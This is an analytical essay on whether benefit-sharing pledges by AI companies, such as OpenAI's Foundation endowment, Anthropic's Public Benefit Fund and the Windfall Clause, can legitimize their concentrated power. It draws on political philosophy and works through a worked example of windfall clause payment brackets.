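# Benefit-sharing pledges and windfall clauses: can promised redistribution legitimize power concentrated in AI companies?

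## What benefit-sharing pledges are and what they are meant to answer

A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise by a company or its owners to pass part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people outside the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made one of the largest. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares. That year it gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations. Both figures come from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

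The grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. That ratio is a little unfair to the Foundation, which began 2025 with about $14 million and got its present stake only when OpenAI reorganized in late October. Giving has also picked up since. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But the gap between a pledge's value on paper and the money distributed is wide elsewhere too. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund in 2026 and has announced no timetable for distributing them, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

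### The worry and the reply

A few companies may gain lasting economic and political power from AI. If machines take over work that people now do for wages, more of the world's income will go to whoever owns the machines. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible future in which a very small number of actors receive unprecedented profits, perhaps alongside mass unemployment, after humanity at large has borne the risks of developing AI. Such profits can also bring political power, because a government that relies on a few firms for growth, tax revenue and its own software may find it hard to refuse their requests.

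The companies have voiced versions of this worry themselves. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "broadly distributed benefits" and to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's founders acknowledged that laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies from the outside the way they constrain other powerful technologies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

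AI companies reply that everyone will share in the gains. When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it said its goal was for most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI could create enormous wealth while destabilizing many workers' lives, and that its new fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Rao (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the announcement came ahead of a record stock market listing and as the public was growing more hostile to AI.

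A pledge can serve as compensation for people whom AI leaves worse off, which one can welcome while still objecting to the company's power. It can also serve as a legitimacy offset, where the promised benefits are used to justify power that would otherwise be objectionable. Companies seldom argue for the offset outright, but O'Keefe and colleagues come fairly close. Besides cushioning job losses, reducing inequality and strengthening ethical norms among developers, they list social stability among their motives, reasoning that people whose living standards hold up are less likely to press for drastic political responses. A sceptic will see these payments as buying quiet, while the paper presents the same payments as protecting progress towards a richer society.

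The obvious alternative is to tax the profits and let elected governments spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but they argue that a voluntary clause requires persuading only individual firms, while tax reform requires political majorities. They add that a clause could send money across borders. This second point is strong because revenue from an American tax on AI profits would go first to Americans, though the people AI displaces may live anywhere.

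### Proceeds and control, right and acceptance

Proceeds are the money or equity value that AI produces. Control rights are legal powers to appoint directors, vote, or veto or halt a company's decisions. A person can have one without the other. In a family bakery, for example, the grandmother might receive a tenth of the profit every year but have no say in how the business is run, while her nephew receives nothing but can dismiss the manager.

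Ordinary shares carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but the two can be legally separated, as they have been at Anthropic. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which examines the prospectus for the November listing, Amazon and Google hold a class of shares with a full claim on profits and no vote on general matters. A single share of another class, held by an entity of the seven founders, carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company with this structure can give away a great deal of money without giving anyone a say in how it is run.

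Legitimacy also comes in two kinds. A holder of power has normative legitimacy if it has a right to that power, whatever people think, and perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful. Either can exist without the other. Both teams may trust a football referee who has secretly taken a bribe, and a whole stadium may boo an honest one who was properly appointed.

Philosophers disagree about what gives someone the right to hold power, and opinion polls can't settle the question because they only measure acceptance. A generous pledge could well make a company more popular, but whether it strengthens the company's right to its position depends on the complaint. Sharing money is at least a relevant response to the objection that the company is keeping all the gains. It is much less clear how it answers the objection that nobody chose the company's executives to decide how AI develops.

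### Five forms of pledge

The promises differ in who makes them and in when anything falls due.

- Under a profit-triggered clause, an AI company promises in advance to donate a rising share of extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, once those profits pass a set fraction of world output.
- Under a profit cap, a company promises a nonprofit everything that investors would have earned above a ceiling, once their returns reach it.
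- With a foundation endowment, a company gives a charity a block of equity at the outset, and the charity undertakes to spend it on the public good at a pace of its own choosing.
- In a personal giving pledge, founders or employees promise part of their own wealth to causes they select, usually for some time after they can sell their shares.
- With equity given to the public, companies promise shares to a government or a public wealth fund on behalf of citizens, on a date that a law or agreement fixes.

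The Windfall Clause is the model for the profit-triggered form. A company that signs owes nothing until its annual profits exceed 0.1 percent of gross world product. The Windfall Clause proposes that companies sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, while the expected cost of the promise is still low.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a profit cap that limited its first round of investors to returns of 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI qualified this commitment in the same announcement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

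In October 2025, OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary equity in a change known as the recapitalization, moving from the profit cap to the foundation endowment. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, or right to more shares, that depends on the company's valuation reaching a milestone. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the nonprofit would now have major resources before AGI arrives. AGI is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

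That is a fair point in the endowment's favour, and even Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, accepts that the nonprofit can start spending sooner. The coalition objects to the loss of the cap, which limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. An endowment pays the nonprofit something if the company does moderately well, while a cap pays it nothing until investors have done extremely well, and then all of the excess.

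The best-known personal pledge comes from Anthropic's seven cofounders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that estimate on the latest private share price. A month later, according to Canelakes, the Associated Press used the price at listing and estimated $112 billion, although the founders had not promised a larger percentage. In its registration papers for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

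The closest any company has come to offering the public equity is OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained whether its stake would consist of new shares or existing ones, possibly including the nonprofit's. Using the nonprofit's shares would reduce what the nonprofit already holds for the public's benefit.

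Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund fits none of the five forms neatly. The company committed 5 percent of its shares, and its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund holds equity now, like an endowment, and can grow with the company's success, a little like a profit-triggered clause. It is closest to a foundation endowment, but it is held in a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns rather than in an independent foundation.

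### The legal forms behind the promises

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn any amount of money but must use it for its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It can pay its investors without limit. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm since the recapitalization. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form gives directors room to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

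A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets for the donor's charitable purpose. If a donor leaves a house as a shelter for the homeless, neither the trustees nor their successors may move in themselves. Despite its name, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is different because it holds voting rights and has no money to distribute. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of the seven directors under rights that Zinner dates to February 2026, months before the listing.

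The beneficiaries of a charity are often too many, or too vaguely described, to protect their own interests in court. American law gives much of that job to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. In its agreement with OpenAI, the office of the California Attorney General (2025) cites its primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI on humanity's behalf, though each answers to the voters of a single state.

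They secured an arrangement in which the nonprofit still appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. All but one of the Foundation's directors at the time of the recapitalization also sat on the company's board, so outside control is weaker in practice than it looks on an organization chart. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* had objected to the plan on the related ground that choosing the board does not guarantee that the nonprofit can stop decisions that favour profit and harm the public.

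### Timeline

- 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- March 2019: OpenAI introduces the profit cap.
- 2019–2020: Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI propose the Windfall Clause.
- 2023: Anthropic presents its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- October 2024: Delaware's attorney general begins reviewing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.
- May 2025: OpenAI gives up that plan and announces that the nonprofit will stay in control.
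- October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalization after both attorneys general agree not to object.
- March 2026: The OpenAI Foundation announces that it will spend at least $1 billion over the next year.
- June 2026: Fortune (2026) reports that all seven Anthropic cofounders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth.
- By September 2026: OpenAI has proposed a 5 percent government stake in AI companies.
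- October 2026: Anthropic announces its Public Benefit Fund.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares at $83 each, which values the company at about $1.5 trillion.

### Questions to ask of any pledge

The same questions apply to any company that makes a pledge. Their order matters because a poor answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, the market value of a stake means little if whoever pledged it is free to keep it.

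1. What objection is the pledge supposed to meet, and what would make the company's power rightful?
2. What event triggers payment, and how much then falls due?
3. Would a company with competitors sign such a promise, and would it keep it once the sums became large?
4. Who has standing, the legal right to bring a claim to court, if the company breaks its word?
5. Does the promise survive a restructuring, a sale or a stock market listing?
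6. What are the promised shares worth, and when can anyone sell them?
7. Is the transfer a gift, or does a law compel it?
8. Do the recipients get proceeds only, or control rights as well?
9. Who picks the recipients, and by what route does money reach an actual person?
10. How much have similar promises delivered in the past?
11. What influence does the giver gain by giving?

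## Setting the test for legitimate power

An imaginary case can help us judge what would make a company's power legitimate. Suppose one company controls most of the world's advanced AI. It decides who may use its models, at what price and for what purposes, and how fast to build stronger ones. It also pays every adult $1,500 a month out of its profits. Nobody has to apply, and the money has arrived on time for years. But the company never signed anything that obliges it to pay, and its board could end the dividend at the next meeting.

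Most people would rather have this dividend than not, but it is harder to say whether it gives the company any more right to its position. Four well-known theories of power lead to different answers.

Philosophers developed these theories mostly for states, which, unlike companies, can tax and imprison people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that recent writers tend to find this focus too narrow. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) sensibly proposes that the more important the interests a decision may override, the stronger the justification it needs. On that view, a company whose choices determine who can find work has far more to justify than the maker of a photo-editing app.

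The philosopher Seth Lazar writes about the power that people gain over others by designing and running computer systems. He asks what ends this power serves, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A dividend mostly addresses the first question.

### Power in kind hands

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, starts from slavery in ancient Rome. A slave with an indulgent master might do much as he liked from day to day, but he was not free, because he acted only with his master's permission. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) builds a general account of domination from this case. You interfere with someone's choice if you remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead the person about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. You dominate someone if you have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if you never use it. In one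 of Pettit's examples, workers can speak freely at election time only because their employer, who could fire them for their political opinions, is willing to let them.

The account rests on a few disputable premises, including that power over a person matters in itself, however likely its holder is to use it, and that corporations and other groups can dominate people as individuals can. Pettit also holds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving home or making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

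Critics complain that on this account almost everyone dominates everyone else, since any group of people could conceivably band together against you. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that can interfere with you now from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. The company in the example already has the power to interfere. A start-up that might one day grow as large does not dominate anyone yet, though people may reasonably worry about it.

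Redistribution can do a lot of good on this theory. Pettit wants welfare laws to support people whose skills new technology has made redundant, partly so that nobody can exploit their poverty to push them into contracts that leave them at someone else's mercy. A warehouse worker who received $1,500 a month could quit a job under a bullying manager.

But the same worker now depends on the company. A family that has taken out a mortgage counting on the dividend has good reason not to annoy the company. A larger dividend would hurt more to lose, so it gives the company more power over people as long as the company can stop paying it.

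If a dividend tops up a decent wage, ending it arguably only puts people back where they started. That argument is much weaker if people have lost their wages to AI and need the dividend for food and rent. Frank Lovett, another theorist of domination, holds that people are dominated when they depend on someone who can arbitrarily withhold what they need to live.

In *Donation without Domination*, the political scientist Robert Taylor defends private charity against Lovett and Pettit. He argues that donors dominate recipients only when recipients have nowhere else to go. If many donors compete, a person who dislikes one donor's terms can turn to another. Taylor accepts that a single benefactor is dangerous, citing Pullman, Illinois, which the industrialist George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. Pullman gave them houses with indoor plumbing, free schooling, smallpox vaccinations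 and an artificial lake. He also banned alcohol, had their homes inspected, restricted speech and the press, and kept rival charities out of town. A company that controls most advanced AI and pays everyone's dividend is much closer to Pullman's position than to that of one donor among many.

Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit's paper examines, thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below other people. In his view, people can rank below the individuals who run a corporation, but not below the corporation itself. Those individuals can avoid treating anyone as an inferior by declining to use their power or to endorse having it. Modest and well-meaning executives might therefore pass Kolodny's test while failing Pettit's. Pettit replies with the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora however kind he is to her. Pettit's view seems more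 convincing for AI companies, because executives leave and their successors inherit the same powers.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when one person's instruction gives another person a duty to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer has three parts. First, a legitimate instruction replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, rather than being added to them. Second, the authority must be justified by reasons that apply to that person regardless of the authority. Third, the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on those reasons by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement.

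An air traffic controller, for example, can see all the planes at once, and every pilot already has reason to avoid a collision. A pilot who second-guessed each instruction would fly less safely, so the controller has the authority to tell pilots when to land.

On Raz's theory, a dividend contributes almost nothing to a company's authority. Paying pilots would not improve the instructions of an air traffic controller who couldn't read the radar, and a monthly payment is likewise no evidence that the company makes good decisions about AI. If its staff really were much better than anyone else at judging which models are safe to release, the theory could give them some authority over that question even if they paid nobody.

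One partial exception is a scheme for sharing the gains of AI with those who lose from it. People may have reason to share these gains but can't easily organize this on their own, so a company that ran such a scheme well could claim some authority over running it. That authority would be much narrower than authority over how AI develops.

Many readers have felt that Raz's account leaves something out. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the complaint that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps one based on consent or community membership. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, makes the related argument that sound results can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. A board of brilliant strangers might well decide better than a parliament, but citizens could still ask who appointed them.

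### A fair share and a fair political chance

The political philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, and then fair equality of opportunity. After that, they would adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they are of the greatest benefit to the worst off.

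To see how the difference principle applies to the dividend, suppose the poorest adults would live on $12,000 a year without advanced AI, $30,000 with AI and the dividend, and $36,000 if the public taxed or owned part of the company instead. The difference principle favours the arrangement that gives the poorest the most, so the dividend fails here, although the company would prefer to compare its $30,000 with $12,000. The dividend passes only if no workable alternative would do more for the poorest.

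Rawls separately required what he called the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that people with similar talents and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing government policy and holding office, whatever their economic class. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, gives the example of free speech, which is worth far more to someone who owns a newspaper. Rawls ranked this requirement above the difference principle, so gains in income can't make up for a failure to meet it. In most areas of life he let people with more money get more use out of their freedom, provided that the worst off also gained, but he made an exception for politics.

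Rawls considered an arrangement much like the imaginary company's dividend, except that the law guaranteed it. Late in his career he compared five kinds of economic system, including one he called welfare-state capitalism, in which private owners hold the productive assets and the state provides a safety net for those who do badly in the market. As Edmundson explains, Rawls rejected this system even with a generous minimum income. He thought it placed no limit on inequalities of wealth, which undermine fair political chances, and that the people who lost out would come to look like dependents instead of equal participants.

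A transfer could do more if it spread ownership as well as income. Rawls thought justice might be compatible with either widely held private ownership of productive assets or public ownership. Edmundson argues that only public ownership of the largest productive assets can protect fair political chances. He does not mean central control by the state. Still, any government with a large role in AI would itself have a great deal of power, and his argument is of limited help with that problem.

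An economy that fell short of Rawls's principles would be unjust, but the power within it would not automatically be illegitimate, because Rawls set a lower bar for legitimacy than for justice. A critic can reasonably call the company's wealth unfair without concluding that nobody need respect its decisions.

### Results and participation

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) uses Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people" to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation and assumes that people have reason to obey decisions that express their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from results and assumes that people have reason to obey a body that serves their common interest by solving problems they can't solve alone.

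The dividend clearly counts as a result, but Scharpf's test of results, government for the people, also requires individual rights, independent courts and other safeguards against the abuse of power. The company could therefore pay a large dividend and still do poorly on that test.

Scharpf also denies that success on one side can fully make up for failure on the other, which leaves room for some trade-off. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, writes that scholars of the European Union have mostly discussed legitimacy as a trade-off between results and participation. Schmidt adds a third element, "throughput", which covers how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the governing process is. So a defender of the company might reasonably say that the dividend gives the public reason to be a little more patient about participation. It would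 be much harder to show that the dividend excuses the company from participation and openness altogether.

Independent central banks are perhaps the closest existing parallel, since their unelected officials make decisions that affect everyone's income. Scharpf points out that legislation normally sets a central bank's purposes and the means it may use, and that legislators can take its independence away. Even the European Central Bank, which is more insulated than most, got its mandate from a treaty that elected governments negotiated, whereas the company in the example chose its own purposes.

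Legislators could still regulate the company, but a politician who proposed to do so would be asking voters to risk $1,500 a month. That could discourage regulation even if the company never threatened anyone.

### The case for accepting the bargain

Thomas Hobbes is the classical philosopher most friendly to a legitimacy offset. He held that rulers are legitimate as long as they protect the people, even if they first won obedience by threats. If protection can legitimize such rulers, a company that ends poverty might seem to have a strong claim to legitimacy too. Few philosophers now go as far as Hobbes, but there are more modest arguments for the offset.

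The simplest justification for benefit-sharing is compensation. If a translator loses her livelihood to AI, someone ought to make up the loss, and the company that profits is an obvious candidate. A court would struggle to trace her loss to any particular model, but a payment to everyone would reach her without such proof.

Redistribution can also be justified as repayment. AI companies train their models on text, images and software that millions of people produced, and on science that taxpayers helped to fund. Nobody can calculate how much any one person's writing contributed to a model, so an equal payment to each adult is a rough but reasonable way to return part of the value.

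I find these arguments convincing as reasons to pay.

These arguments for payment do much less to justify the company's power. If the translator has a right to compensation and the public has a right to repayment, the company owes them the money and may not stop paying whenever it likes. But paying that debt does not give the company a right to its power.

The strongest argument for benefit-sharing pledges is that redistributing money can remedy unequal power. Wealth pays for lobbyists, lawyers and newspapers, and it lets people refuse bad jobs. If the main problem with the rise of AI companies is unequal wealth, then moving enough of that wealth to everyone else reduces the problem directly. Pettit and Rawls could both accept much of this argument.

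Promised redistribution can legitimize an AI company's power only if the transfer is large and permanent enough to leave the owners with noticeably less power. A dividend that the company can cancel leaves their wealth and control intact. Some of the company's power also depends little on wealth. Even with modest profits, it could decide which hospitals, newspapers or governments may use its best models.

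### Gifts, consent and the choice of causes

People who rely on a gift can't demand it as they could an entitlement, so they have reason to please the giver. Waiters who live on tips, for example, learn to smile at rude customers, which waiters on a good wage have less need to do. Many theorists in Pettit's tradition favour an unconditional basic income for this reason, and some want constitutions to guarantee it. As Robert Taylor explains, they worry that welfare officials with too much discretion could dominate the poor just as a rich benefactor could. Having a government pay the dividend instead of a company would not be enough if officials could still cut people off as they pleased.

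Consent is also missing. John Locke wrote that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent", a line the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Taking the company's money is weak evidence of consent, because someone who sent it back would still live with every decision the company makes about AI.

Hardly anyone has expressly consented to their own government either, so the absence of consent can't condemn the company without also condemning most states. Wendt (2025), in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy*, a review of a book by the philosopher Matthias Brinkmann, notes that some philosophers base the right to rule on natural duties of justice rather than on consent. Democratic states can offer a vote in place of consent, but the company offers nothing comparable.

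The remaining complaint is that givers choose the causes. A cash dividend largely avoids this problem because each person decides how to spend the money. But unelected people decide what foundations and corporate funds support. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of private power that deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. Wealthy donors direct money to public purposes with little accountability, often with the help of tax breaks.

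Reich also defends foundations because they can fund long, risky experiments that businesses and elected governments tend to avoid. Taylor's defence is that a variety of donors protects recipients from any one of them, and he notes that about 89 percent of Americans give to charity in some form each year. This variety is a safeguard, but it is less reassuring when a single foundation holds more than $100 billion. Whether such gifts buy influence is an empirical question.

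### Four conditions for a pledge

These arguments suggest four conditions against which to check any pledge.

- **Entitlement:** recipients can claim the benefit as a right, under a rule that does not depend on the giver's mood.
- **Irrevocability:** the giver cannot cancel the promise or rewrite its terms alone.
- **A say for those affected:** people who live with the company's decisions about AI have a part in making them.
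- **Contestability:** people can challenge a decision before an independent body with the power to change it.

Entitlement and irrevocability are easy to confuse. Employees may be legally entitled to this year's bonus under a scheme that their employer can revoke next year. A founder may irrevocably give shares to a foundation that picks its own grantees, so no particular person is entitled to a grant.

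Pettit's theory supports entitlement because a right frees people from relying on goodwill. Rawls's does too, because he wanted citizens to share in the economy as equals, not dependents. Taylor would reject entitlement as a strict requirement, since he thinks competition between donors can protect people who have no right to any particular donor's help. Raz's theory gives it no special weight, because a right to money doesn't make anyone's instructions better to follow.

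The case for irrevocability also rests mainly on Pettit. Raz's approach counts against making it absolute, because a promise that once served people well may serve them badly when circumstances change. Scharpf's account of central banks suggests a sensible compromise, in which a democratic legislature can change the terms but the giver can't.

The demand for a say comes most directly from Scharpf's input legitimacy and Rawls's fair political chances. Hobbes would reject it outright. In Raz's theory, a say matters only to the extent that it improves decisions, a feature Rondel criticizes. Kolodny leaves open whether officials must give everyone equal influence to avoid treating them as inferiors. Deciding who should have a say is also difficult in practice. Scharpf observes that a German interest-rate decision could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had voted on it, and the effects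 of decisions about AI cross borders at least as easily. Votes, board seats and vetoes would each give people a different kind of say.

Suppose the imaginary company now moves a large block of shares into a public trust, and the law gives every adult a claim to the income. The dividend then meets the conditions of entitlement and irrevocability, and people no longer have to please the company to keep their money. This is a major improvement, but the company still decides alone how to build and release AI, so the new offer doesn't help meet the conditions that concern control.

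Pettit's concern with unchecked power, the courts and rights in Scharpf's output legitimacy, and Schmidt's emphasis on accountability all support contestability. Hobbes would again reject it, and Raz would limit it, since an instruction that everyone may reopen at any moment can't replace their own judgement. Scharpf also warns that the more people who can block a decision, the harder it is to act. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model may need to withdraw it within the hour and answer challenges afterwards.

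## Reading the trigger and the amount in a windfall clause

People can claim a benefit as a right only if the promise specifies when payment is due and how much is owed. The Windfall Clause sets both with a formula, so anyone can work out what a company would owe and look for ways to avoid paying it.

The name "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it, because they were unsure whether company directors, who have duties to shareholders, could legally promise to give away so much money. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). By the time the full proposal appeared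 in 2020, O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund the research.

Under the clause, an AI company signs a contract with a distributor, which will receive the money and pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that a state or a university could sign too, but they write mainly for private companies. The payment depends on the company's total annual profit before income tax, including profit unrelated to AI. Counting all profit is sensible because nobody could reliably say how much of a search engine's earnings came from AI.

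Profits count as a windfall once they reach about 1 percent of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Small payments begin at a tenth of that level. They let the company and the distributor practice while little is at stake, and they make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. The thresholds are shares of world output because a profit that looks enormous today might look modest in a much larger economy.

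### The schedule and a worked example

O'Keefe and colleagues offer the following schedule as an illustration, not a firm proposal. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion, a round figure for today's economy. A different figure would change the dollar amounts but not the percentages.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
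| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. Let *p* be the company's profit divided by world output. The company then owes a share *D* of world output:

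- *D* = 0 when *p* is at most 0.001
- *D* = 0.01 × (*p* − 0.001) when *p* is between 0.001 and 0.01
- *D* = 0.00009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 0.01) when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.10
- *D* = 0.01809 + 0.50 × (*p* − 0.10) when *p* is above 0.10

The constants 0.00009 and 0.01809 are what the company owes on the lower brackets. Here is the calculation for a company whose profit equals 2 percent of world output, or $2.4 trillion.

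1. On the first $120 billion it owes nothing.
2. On the next $1.08 trillion it owes 1 percent, or $10.8 billion.
3. On the remaining $1.2 trillion it owes 20 percent, or $240 billion.
4. The total is $250.8 billion, which is 0.209 percent of world output and about 10.5 percent of the company's profit.

Nearly all of the money comes from the 20 percent bracket. A company with a profit of exactly $1.2 trillion would be the most profitable in history but would owe only $10.8 billion, or 0.9 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, already gives a similar share of its pre-tax earnings, about 1 percent, to charity.

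Measuring profit against world output can also shrink the payment if AI makes the whole economy grow quickly. Suppose world output doubles to $240 trillion while the company still earns $2.4 trillion. Its profit falls to 1 percent of world output, and its payment falls from $250.8 billion to $21.6 billion. The smaller payment would be reasonable if everyone shared in the growth, but the clause exists for the case in which many people do not. A drafter could set the thresholds in dollars at signing and raise them each year by inflation and a modest allowance for growth.

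### A chip company above the lowest threshold

In 2018, only the oil producer Saudi Aramco made a profit above 0.1 percent of world output, at about $111 billion. Apple had the second-highest profit, well below that threshold.

NVIDIA, whose chips run much of today's AI, has also passed the $120 billion threshold. NVIDIA (2026) reported income before tax of $141.4 billion for the six months to late July. However, $23.7 billion of this was gains on shares in other companies, and without them the figure would have been $117.7 billion, just under the threshold. A contract therefore needs to specify whether such gains count, since they can disappear when markets fall.

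In the next quarter, the three months to late October, NVIDIA reported $77.5 billion in operating income, which excludes gains on shares. That brings the nine-month total to about $195 billion, which would clearly pass the threshold, since world output would have to be above $195 trillion for it to fall short.

If NVIDIA had signed the clause and its financial year had ended in October, it would have owed 1 percent of the $75 billion above the threshold, or about $750 million. In the last quarter of that year alone, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

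It is also unclear whether the clause was meant for a company like NVIDIA. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind companies that build or use AI systems capable of earning windfall profits. NVIDIA earns most of its money by selling equipment to such companies, and data centres brought in 93 percent of its revenue in the October quarter. If the aim is to share the wealth that AI creates, a clause signed only by AI developers would leave out one of the companies that have gained the most from AI so far.

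### Choosing what to count

The obvious alternative to profit is the company's market value. O'Keefe and colleagues find this option especially promising, because managers can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. But a company might owe money before it has earned any. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 1.25 percent of world output. If the same brackets applied to market value, Anthropic would owe about $71 billion at once and a similar amount the next year on the same value. A clause based on market value would need lower rates, or a single payment each time the company reached a new level.

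Paying in shares would make this easier. A company could promise to issue a set number of new shares to a nonprofit once its profit or market value passed a threshold. The company would not need cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the company.

The amount a company owes can depend heavily on whether the clause counts profits annually or cumulatively. Under annual counting, a company that earns nothing one year and $2.4 trillion the next owes $250.8 billion, while a company that earns the same total in two equal years owes only $21.6 billion. This gives companies a reason to spread their profits evenly. Cumulative counting removes that incentive, but investors would then want to deduct early losses first, which could delay payment for a long time. OpenAI's profit cap also counted returns cumulatively.

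Marginal rates are easier to justify. Suppose a company owed a flat 10 percent of its entire profit once that profit reached $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on $1.19 trillion but $120 billion on $1.2 trillion, and it would have to earn about $1.32 trillion to keep as much as it did at $1.19 trillion. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to keep its reported profit below the threshold. A flat rate from the first dollar would avoid this problem and raise money sooner, but it would cost a company money from the day it signed.

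### Who hands out the money, and to whom

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to make grants wherever the evidence suggested they would do the most good. Its managers would come from several countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Its oversight body might include AI companies.

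The expert fund would probably do the most good per dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good for the money than cash grants. But nobody would be entitled to a grant from the fund, whereas the beneficiaries of a trust could hold its trustees to account. The trust therefore comes closer to the condition of entitlement. Each person would receive only about $30 a year if the $250.8 billion in the worked example were divided equally among some 8.2 billion people.

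Under the AI for Good Fund, a company could count donated computing or access to its models towards what it owed, provided the fund had asked for them. If the contract let the company value these donations at list price, it could settle part of its debt with products that cost it very little. Valuing them at cost would be fairer.

### How a company could grow rich or powerful without paying

A company can keep its profit low for as long as it has things it wants to buy. Suppose the company in the worked example had spent another $1.3 trillion on renting computers to train new models. Its profit would fall to $1.1 trillion and its payment from $250.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Buying data centres would lower profit more slowly, because accountants spread the cost over several years. The company might be spending this money in good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to be able to reinvest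 prudently without penalty, but they leave the accounting rules for later work.

If a company's sales and computing costs rose together for years while its profit stayed just below a threshold, that would suggest it was spending to avoid the trigger. The contract could add back to profit any spending on research and computing above an agreed share of revenue, or set a separate trigger based on revenue. Either rule would leave a company in close competition with less to spend than rivals that had not signed.

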